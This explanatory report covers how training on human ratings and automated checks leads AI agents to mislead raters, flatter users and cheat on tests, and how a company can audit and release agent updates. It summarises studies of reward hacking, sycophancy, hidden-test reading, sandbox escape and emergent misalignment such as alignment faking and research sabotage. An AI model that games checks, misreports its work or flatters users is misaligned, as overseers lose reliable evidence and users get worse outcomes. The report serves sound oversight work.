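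In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether careful raters can resist answers that only look right. In the first of two tasks, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct. They could read the story, a model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the second, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

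The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one model against a reward model built from human judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. None of this training made the models much more accurate, but it changed how people judged them:

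| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, though they put in at least as much effort with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically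 failed the first.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the training half of this experiment. (Carroll also worked on the booking experiment.) They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model in training saw only the story's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could only learn to be persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of this fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

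Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment that used general preferences, this time with the whole story available. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the lost improvement. Even with the cut stories, the newer model didn't become less accurate as its reward rose, whereas accuracy had fallen slightly in their copy of the original set-up. The new model or the new prompt may have prevented this, but they didn't test the two separately. They also didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluation.

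The finding about the evaluators therefore stands, since people did accept more of the wrong outputs. It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs when the truth is available and the reward model can recognise it. A deployed agent may also have facts that the customer lacks. The refund agent can read the delivery record, for example, just as the booking agent could see the error and the shopping chatbot could see the products' features. In the booking and shopping experiments, the model learned to make false claims even though it had the facts, but its raters were simulated.

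Giving raters the evidence seems an obvious remedy. The rerun supports it for an automated rater, though the model in training got the missing text back at the same time. For people, access alone isn't enough. Wen and colleagues' readers had the whole story, about 5,000 tokens, but only three minutes to find the relevant passage.

Expert reviewers can take more time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit established the correct answers for the reading test. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is roughly the best result expert review could achieve, because training on correctness is equivalent to having reviewers who are never wrong and can mark every output. The refund company's auditors see only a few hundred cases and sometimes disagree, and the experiment doesn't show how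 much of the benefit would remain under those conditions.

A critic model might save the experts time by pointing out possible errors for a person to check, instead of filtering the data by itself as in the booking experiment. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had not tested most such aids on errors that look convincing. Their own test of an automated detector gives some reason for doubt. The detector, which used a model's internal activations, was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

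### The appeal of agreement

An agent can also win approval by agreeing with people. Because agreement is often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as sycophancy only when the user's claim called for correction or caution. The paper traces sycophancy through three stages, using a language model as the grader. The grader's verdicts matched human verdicts about 92% of the time on two sets of examples.

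They first examined three public collections of human preferences and found that people favored agreeable answers less than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. In one collection, where crowdworkers played the user, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where real users compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

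Much of that preference was for agreement with correct claims. The collections differed most on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, where Chatbot Arena's users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company could therefore reduce the problem by choosing its raters and their instructions carefully, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these preferences to test how much that would help.

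Using an LLM judge instead of people can reintroduce the bias through the judge's rubric. The researchers selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked a language model to write rubrics for them without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and on a rubric that favoured the opposite value.

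After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The effect is small given that the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 values picked at random moved agreement in both directions. But the gap with the opposite rubrics was still widening, from 1.1 points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. A refund company that adds "shows empathy" to its rubric should check whether the judge rewards giving in.

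The largest effect involved no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, as an assistant with a memory might, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested. The average increase was 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. When a long conversation came between the profile and the question, agreement was still 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no profile.

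The users and their questions were synthetic, and the models only wrote replies. Still, the result fits what OpenAI said after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction. A refund agent could decide on a request without the customer's profile and use the profile only to word the reply, but the study did not test this.

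Users may not notice when a chatbot's agreement makes their work worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs with help from chatbots. Each student used one chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. On a scale where 0% is the faulty program and 100% is the fully repaired one, students improved the program by 4.8% with the chatbot that endorsed their mistakes and 49.3% with the one that corrected them. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

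The study's design partly explains the size of that gap. The researchers instructed the first chatbot to be sycophantic, and both chatbots received a list of the student's misconceptions from a model that had seen the solutions. An ordinary chatbot would have no such list, so its corrections would probably be less useful. The equal ratings are more troubling because the students could see their program's scores as they worked, although it is hard to judge a score without knowing what a good one would be.

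### How people check an agent's work

Agents add to these difficulties because they do much of their work out of sight. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI and found that they checked its work less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the system had done well before. Some kept replying to an agent and approving its steps but paid attention only to whether the final result worked. One looked closely at an agent's work only when something went wrong. Another began checking more carefully after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

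The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't catch. People easily found the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others and remained confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

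Such users would penalize visible failures in their ratings but miss many silent ones. Training an agent on these ratings might reduce both, but it would give the agent a much stronger incentive to avoid the visible ones. Wen and colleagues' programming model had changed in this direction, since its faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests more often than before.

Feedback should therefore work best where a mistake soon becomes obvious to the person giving it, as when code won't run or a restaurant has no record of the booking. Showing users every step the agent took doesn't reliably expose less obvious mistakes, and a long list of sensible actions can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People given a detailed log of its steps missed small errors that had large effects.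 Other displays that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents instead produce evidence suited to the task and the person checking it. For a program that processes data, this might be a short note on how it handled missing values. For a refund, it might be the delivery record next to the rule the agent applied. The paper does not measure any benefit from such evidence, and it leaves open how to judge whether the evidence helps.

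Most of these findings come from set exercises, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes as a general weakness of research on oversight. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose from a mistake and may check more carefully, or they may be busier and check less. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted or objected to the agent on half of their prompts, so they didn't accept everything, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults they missed.

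A company can measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss by adding cases with known mistakes to their queue. An audit of 400 random decisions by the current refund agent would contain about 24 undeserved refunds. If the reviewers caught half of them, they would report 12, and the agent would seem to make this mistake half as often as it does. If they also caught half of the planted mistakes, the company could correct the figure by doubling it, provided the planted mistakes were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

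## When agents exploit automated checks

Expert reviewers can read only a small share of an agent's work, so companies also use automated checks, such as test programs that compare a result with the expected one and LLM judges that grade it against a rubric. Developers can run these checks on every task, and they often use the verdicts as rewards. Training then reinforces any behavior that passes, including cheating.

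### What each check can miss

A test covers only the cases that someone thought to include. The refund company could use a program to check that the order exists, that the customer claimed in time and that the payment doesn't exceed the price. A refund to someone who dropped their own kettle would pass all three tests.

Software tests can be just as uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote for slow programs, and only one fix in nine included a performance test. For 17 of 28 merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the original code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. In separate measurements of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

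Other tests reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to validate one specific change, so the test may fail a different solution that is just as good. If training uses such a test, an agent gets no reward for a good solution that the test rejects, but it gets the full reward if it works out what the test accepts.

A test of the result also doesn't show how the agent got it. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 completed a cybersecurity exercise by looking up a solution online. Composer 2.5 did something similar when it reconstructed missing code from leftover files. That might help a programmer who had lost the source code, but a reward for passing the tests would teach Composer to search for leftovers instead of writing the code. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* mentions that Cursor's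 synthetic tasks can include cleaning up what remains of a deleted feature. With so many tasks, the clean-up was likely to miss some remnants.

Rubrics also have gaps. If a refund rubric awards marks for opening the delivery record, the agent can open it, ignore its contents and still get the marks. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, call the general problem compression because a score reduces very different behaviour to the same number, so a sound argument and an invented one can earn the same reward.

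An LLM judge can read the whole trajectory, but the agent wrote much of it. If the agent writes that a photo shows the damage and the judge cannot see the photo, the judge can only assess whether the claim sounds plausible. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that improved coding agents and their LLM reviewers together. The reviewers were eventually instructed to count only defects visible in the proposed change, and one was instructed to pass the code if the evidence was balanced. Only the reviewer that scored highest on cases with known answers distinguished code that failed its tests from code that passed, so the others gave the agents little reason to write correct code.

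The judges used by Airbnb and by Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that agreement with people varies widely. Even a high agreement rate can be misleading if the judge's errors all favour the same behaviour.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a judge assesses every refusal correctly but accepts every grant, because the agent always explains why the customer qualifies. The judge would agree with a perfect auditor on 94% of the current agent's decisions, differing only on the 600 undeserved grants. But an agent that granted all 10,000 requests would get full marks from this judge, though only 60% of its decisions would be correct. Because the judge never marks down a grant, training would push the agent to grant whenever it was unsure. The company should therefore measure agreement separately for grants and refusals, as with customers' ratings, and measure it again after training in case the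 agent has learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### Passing tests and doing acceptable work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how far test results overstate the quality of agents' code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real past problems in open-source software, scored by automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

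Maintainers don't always agree about which changes are good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR treated that rate as a full score, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to untidy code or a departure from the project's standards, which matters less to a user than whether the program works. But they also found that some of these changes broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

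The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR found weak evidence that the gap had widened over time, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR counted only the models that had led the benchmark at their release. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found a similar pattern on 18 tasks, where agents often wrote working code that needed further changes to its tests, formatting or quality before anyone could use it.

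Most of this gap could arise without cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs in which many apparent hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that passed weak tests. The distinction matters to a company looking for the cause, but faulty attempts and cheating earn the same reward, so training reinforces both.

### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests whether agents break stated rules to complete a task. According to the Fakti.bg news report *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, results announced on 1 December 2026 put the rate of rule-breaking across 25 scenarios at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

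The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Gray Swan's scenarios in more detail and reports results for a model called Beam. Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 attempts. In a security exercise, it stayed within the permitted area in all five attempts when it could solve the exercise there, but left in four of five when the only solution lay outside. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 20 such comparisons, so even these small samples suggest that agents are more likely to cheat when they can't solve a task within the rules.

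Other tests give very different rates. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five cheated at least sometimes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks that let them skip checks or tamper with the scoring. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested for exploits in very long programming tasks.

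| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, as reported by Fakti.bg | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench, as reported by IT Brew | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder | 7.8% | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Thaman | 0% | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *SWE-Marathon*, models with 200 runs | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 26.0% (GPT-5.5) |

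These rates don't estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary use, because the testers chose tasks that gave them an opportunity to cheat. Rates vary widely with the choice of tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the same four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where contradictory tests make it impossible to pass honestly, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another programming benchmark. On the paper's own tasks, agents tended to cheat more when the work was harder.

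Whether agents cheat also depends on the kind of opportunity they have. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found cheating in most runs on one task and in none on another. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 usually checked which test items a model had failed, wrote training examples to cover them and tested the model again. GPT models cheated less often, mostly by repeating the same training with different random starting points and keeping the best score.

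*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore recommends that anyone who publishes a cheating rate state what counted as cheating, how many independent runs there were, whether the agent could see the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after someone closed the loophole. It also discusses a comparison from Thaman's benchmark, in which DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. This suggests that the training increased cheating, but the comparison covers only one model family.

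Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* avoids artificial tasks by collecting 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted the incidents into categories, and nobody has verified that they happened as described. The model labelled only 6.0% as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness, and rated the harm as negligible in 40.7%. The collection can't show how often agents cheat, because it leaves out tasks that went well and cheating that users didn't notice.

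### Whether learned cheating spreads

An agent that learns to cheat on tests might also start to misbehave in other ways. Two Anthropic studies reached different conclusions about this.

MacDiarmid and colleagues ran the first study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model trained only to predict text, told it about ways to cheat, and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic actually used. As expected, it learned to cheat. According to the team's summary, which Zvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, other bad behaviour appeared at the same point in training. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, sabotaged research and pretended to share its developers' aims.

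In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them broken or easy to exploit. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the resulting model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated on many kinds of graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on requests that didn't involve grading or cheating. For example, it refused to help with violence or to escape from its developers' control. It did such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

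Cheating spread in both studies, but in the second it spread only to other graded tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* also found that training models on examples of cheating that did minor harm made them cheat much more on graded tasks where the harm was serious. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The term fits Hacker Opus well, since its behaviour changed when a grader appeared.

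The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues began with a model that had not yet learned to be an assistant, and taught it about cheating through specially written documents. Qi and colleagues started from a version of Claude. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. It also describes the AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce the 2025 result with openly available models. Those models consistently learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour less consistently. Both results suggest that the documents or the original model mattered, although the training tasks also differed.

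Whether the model sees cheating as acceptable behaviour for an assistant may matter as much. In the 2025 study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may similarly have treated cheating as a legitimate way to get through training. The blog compares this with an earlier experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in general, but not when the user had asked for the code for a cybersecurity class. This explanation fits all three results, but nobody has tested it by repeating the two Anthropic studies and changing only how the cheating is presented to the model.

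Another, simpler possibility is that models act differently when they can tell someone is grading them. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that cheating in tests may therefore be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. A reply to the essay describes another training run that produced no malicious behaviour, but successful cheating was very rare in that run, so it can't show what frequent cheating would have done.

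For a company with a live feedback loop, Qi and colleagues' result is less reassuring than it first appears, because every request the refund agent handles is a graded task if ratings or automated checks feed into its next update. The agent may also be able to detect this, as in Shao and colleagues' simulation, where its memory included the ratings of its earlier decisions. Cheating within a test can also affect systems outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems because an outside company had set up a test environment incorrectly.

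### Remedies

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write code that works only on the cases it has seen. But when Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems in *EvilGenie*, hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while an LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests also don't catch a copied solution if it is correct. Agents must also be unable to access the tests, because in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* some agents searched for the hidden tests and read them.

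Several judges, like an ensemble of reward models, help only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of cheats independently, both will miss only 4%. If the same false statements by the agent lead both to the wrong verdict, they could miss the same 20%. The refund company would therefore gain more from a judge that checks the agent's claims against the order database than from a second judge that reads the same conversation.

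*SWE-Marathon* combined different kinds of check. Its developers tried to break each task before using it, blocked certain actions while the agent worked, and had another agent inspect qualities that ordinary tests couldn't measure. Across 1,300 runs, agents kept trying to cheat, but none of the cheats that the auditors identified earned a reward, so training on those rewards would not have reinforced them. The auditors may have missed cheats that left no trace.

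Rewarding an agent for admitting failure gives it an honest alternative to guessing or cheating. Suppose the refund agent earns 0.4, instead of the zero in the earlier example, when it admits that it can't decide and passes the case to staff. If a decision still earns +1 when a check accepts it and −1 when the check rejects it, the agent does better by passing staff any case with less than a 70% chance of acceptance. But a cheat that the check misses 80% of the time earns 0.6 on average, so the check would have to catch more than 30% of cheats, rather than 20%, for admitting failure to earn more. A larger reward for admissions would lower that threshold, but it would also send more easy cases to staff.

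Agents that cheat often have the information they would need to admit it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Graders judged that seven agents had cheated in 57.1% of runs, and the agents frequently submitted results they had recognised as invalid. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit reason in 72% of cheating episodes, and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that describes a shortcut as legitimate work won't report it as a failure, so the company still needs to check the agent's account of its work.

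Repairing the tasks can remove most of the weaknesses that agents exploit. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to search ten benchmarks and found 219 weaknesses. On four of the benchmarks, automatic repairs reduced the share of tasks that agents could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. The search can miss weaknesses that a more capable agent would find, so a company has to repeat it as its own agent improves.

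Anthropic hypothesizes, with some supporting evidence, that better training environments explain why its newer models show less of the biased reasoning it examined after the security incidents. Its tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was, and it has since added a deliberately faulty exercise with no permitted solution. A refund company could similarly test its agent by giving it claims that the records can't settle and checking whether it invents evidence or asks for help.

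Telling an agent not to cheat is the easiest remedy, but it has mixed results. In *BAITBENCH*, asking for valid results reduced cheating by only 6.2 percentage points. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, most models cheated less as the instructions disclosed more about the weakness in the task. But operators can disclose only the weaknesses they already know about, and fixing those would be safer in most cases.

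Forbidding cheating during training can make matters worse, according to the 2025 Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A plausible reason is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to disregard instructions, while a model with permission can cheat without disobeying. Developers call giving this permission "inoculation prompting". It may stop the wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't stop the cheating. If the refund company told its agent during training that any decision that passed the checks was acceptable, the agent might stay honest elsewhere but still learn to grant undeserved refunds.

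## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

Suppose the refund company has retrained its agent and must decide whether to let the new version, the candidate, handle everyone's refunds. A higher reward doesn't show that the candidate makes better decisions, because training raises the reward whether or not the decisions improve. The company needs to design a test before seeing any results, since a team that has worked on an update for a month can find reasons to release it after almost any result.

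### Setting the terms in advance

The company first writes down a target that an auditor can apply to a single case. The refund agent's target is to refund customers who qualify under company policy and refuse the rest. The company then lists the harms that would block a release no matter how good the other results were. For this agent, they might include telling a customer that a failed payment went through, paying a claim twice, or showing a customer someone else's order.

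Developers can easily specify a convenient measure instead of the target. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Cappelli (2026), an executive who sells training software, gives a medical-supply company's "containment rate" as a business objective. This is the share of calls that the model handles without passing them to a person. But some callers are in a panic, and Cappelli says the right response may be to fetch a person or contact the emergency services. An agent trained only on containment would lose reward for doing so.

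The US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of medical devices whose software changes after sale to choose their measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the result and doesn't make the change. It may test again if the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. A refund company that copied this rule should limit the number of retests, because a bad update with a 10% chance of passing each test by luck has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

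Random audits are poor at ruling out rare harms. If auditors find no false payment messages in 900 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 900, or 0.33%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 33 false messages a week. A program that compares every promise of money with the payment record would be a better check.

### Keeping some evidence out of the reward

The company sets aside some audited cases for testing and never trains on them. If audits also contribute to the reward, the reward must use audits of other cases. The FDA likewise asks manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data and to describe how they prevent access to the test data during development.

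Using the test cases to choose between candidates also makes the result less reliable. If 20 equally good candidates are each tested on a fresh sample of 900 cases, the one with the highest score will on average look about two percentage points better than it is. The company should test the winner again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

At least one outcome should stay out of the reward too. Bank disputes reveal wrong refusals but not undeserved refunds, so the company might also count refunded items that customers reported as broken but returned undamaged. Neither measure catches everything, but an agent can't improve both just by becoming more lenient.

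### From fixed tasks to real customers

The candidate then goes through four stages. Its mistakes can't affect customers in the first two, but can affect a growing number of them in the last two.

1. Fixed tasks. Both versions decide the same set of requests with known answers, including rare and difficult ones. This is cheap enough to repeat for every candidate, as Cursor does with its regression checks, but old tasks may not resemble this month's requests.
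2. Replayed or shadow traffic. In a replay, the candidate decides past requests. In shadow mode, it receives copies of live requests while the current agent alone answers customers, and the system blocks any payment it tries to make. Both methods use the real mix of requests, but no customer reacts to the candidate. If it asks a question that the current agent didn't ask, there is no answer for it to read.
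3. A small share of customers. With 5% of customers, the candidate handles about 500 requests a week. If its accuracy is five points lower, it makes 25 extra mistakes a week instead of 500.
4. A wider release, in steps, with enough time at each step for complaints and audits to arrive.

In the second stage, auditors only have to read the cases where the two versions differ, because when both grant or both refuse a request, they are equally right or wrong. Suppose, in another invented example, that the candidate alone is wrong on 6.5% of requests and the current agent alone is wrong on 1.5%, so accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. A replay of about 250 requests would detect this drop about 80% of the time, and auditors would need to read only 20 of them. This comparison leaves out every case where the candidate asked a question that went unanswered, and those may be the hardest.

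### How many decisions to audit

In a live test, the two versions serve different customers, so auditors have to read a random sample from each. The number of audits needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two versions' true shares of correct decisions. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 85% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 audits per version. At ten minutes each, the 1,800 audits would take 300 hours.

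Because the difference is squared, small declines are very expensive to detect:

| Candidate's true accuracy (current agent 85%) | Audits needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 75% | 250 |
| 80% | 900 |
| 84% | 20,500 |

The last figure is more than two weeks' worth of requests for each version. With only 400 audits per version, the company would have less than an even chance of detecting a fall to 80%.

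Auditors' mistakes increase the number of audits needed. If auditors misjudge 10% of right decisions and 10% of wrong ones, a true gap of five points between versions looks like a gap of four, and the company needs almost 1,800 audits per version instead of 900. Auditors also shouldn't know which version made a decision, in case they expect the new one to be better.

The candidate may be worse than the current agent even if a test finds no significant difference between them. If both score 85% on 900 audits each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 3.3 points either side of zero, so after a full release the candidate could still be making 330 more mistakes a week. The company should decide on the largest fall in score it would accept, and release the candidate only if the interval excludes anything larger. If the two versions are equally good, it takes about 800 audits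 of each to rule out a five-point fall with 80% power, and about 5,000 to rule out a two-point fall.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of mistake changes. In the earlier example of an agent trained on approval, accuracy was back at 85% after 1,800 refusals had become grants, but undeserved refunds had risen from 600 to 1,500 a week and now made up all the mistakes. An audit of overall accuracy would not distinguish this agent from the original, but auditing about 220 grants from each version would usually be enough to detect the rise in undeserved refunds from 10.5% to 20% of grants.

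### Why the analysis has to count customers

A live test should assign each customer to one version, because someone who met both would bring expectations from one to the other. But a customer's requests tend to resemble each other, so three decisions about one person provide less information than three decisions about three people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

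where *m* is the number of audited decisions per customer and ρ measures how similar one customer's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three decisions each and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.6, so the company needs 1,440 audits per version instead of 900. An analysis that treats every request as independent, as Meta's did with prompts, will report more certainty than the data supports. One remedy is to audit a single randomly chosen decision per customer, though frequent claimants then count for less than their share of the requests.

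Even when customers are randomly assigned to the old or new version, the comparison can be biased if they influence each other. If people who receive undeserved refunds from the new version tell their friends, some of whom use the old version, undeserving claims will rise in both groups. The comparison would understate the new version's harm. Assigning whole regions to each version would reduce this problem, but there are far fewer regions than customers, so the results would be less precise.

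### Frequent updates

Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 34 updates a week. If a company tested that many harmless updates at the 5% level, it would see an average of 1.7 "significant" changes a week, with an 83% chance of at least one. Dividing the 5% threshold by 34 would bring the weekly chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but each test would need roughly twice as many audits. Checking one long test every day and stopping at the first significant result also makes false alarms more likely.

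The opposite error, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. Suppose each update lowers the refund agent's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. To detect that drop between one version and the next, the company would have to audit about two million decisions from each. After 50 updates, or ten days, accuracy would have fallen by five points, even though each version had looked as good as the one before. Auditing 900 decisions per version would probably reveal the fall, but only if the company compared the latest version with the one from ten days earlier. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the last version and the original.

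A refund company has little reason to update every five hours, since its most important evidence takes weeks to arrive. It could release one well-audited version a month. A company that updates several times a day could automatically check every version for harms serious enough to block its release, and run the full audit once a week to compare the current version with a fixed older one.

### A group that stays on the old version

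After a wider release, the company keeps some randomly chosen customers on the old version, perhaps 5% for three months. This gives bank disputes and returned parcels time to arrive, and shows whether customers change what they claim once they are used to the new agent. Comparing the two groups also helps explain sudden changes. If repeat contacts rise in both groups after a holiday, the update probably isn't the cause.

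The company should compare all the customers it originally assigned to each version, including those who have stopped buying. Otherwise an agent that drives away the people it treats worst will seem to improve. The company must also freeze the old version's memory or keep it separate. If both versions write to the same memory, the old one will learn from the new one and the comparison will become steadily less reliable.

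If the new version is five percentage points more accurate, keeping the group's 500 weekly requests on the old one causes 25 avoidable mistakes a week, so the company should set an end date for the group in advance.

### Warning signs

The company can monitor some measures daily, long before an audit is complete. They don't prove that an update is bad, but they suggest where to look for problems.

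| Sign | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises while audited accuracy stays flat | The agent is pleasing customers without deciding better, or its replies are simply better worded | Undeserved refunds and wrong refusals, separately |
| More refusals, or more questions before a decision | The agent is avoiding actions that can bring a penalty | Whether the answers to its questions affected the decision |
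| Fewer hard cases attempted | The agent hands over anything that might lower its score | Accuracy on all requests, including those it passed to staff |
| More repeat contacts | The first answer didn't solve the problem, or customers have learned that asking again works | Whether the second request got a different decision |
| A narrower range of actions | Training has made the agent repeat a few routines | How often it still opens the delivery record, and whether it still refuses anyone |
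| More claims per order | Customers have adapted to a more lenient agent | The same figure for regions still on the old version |

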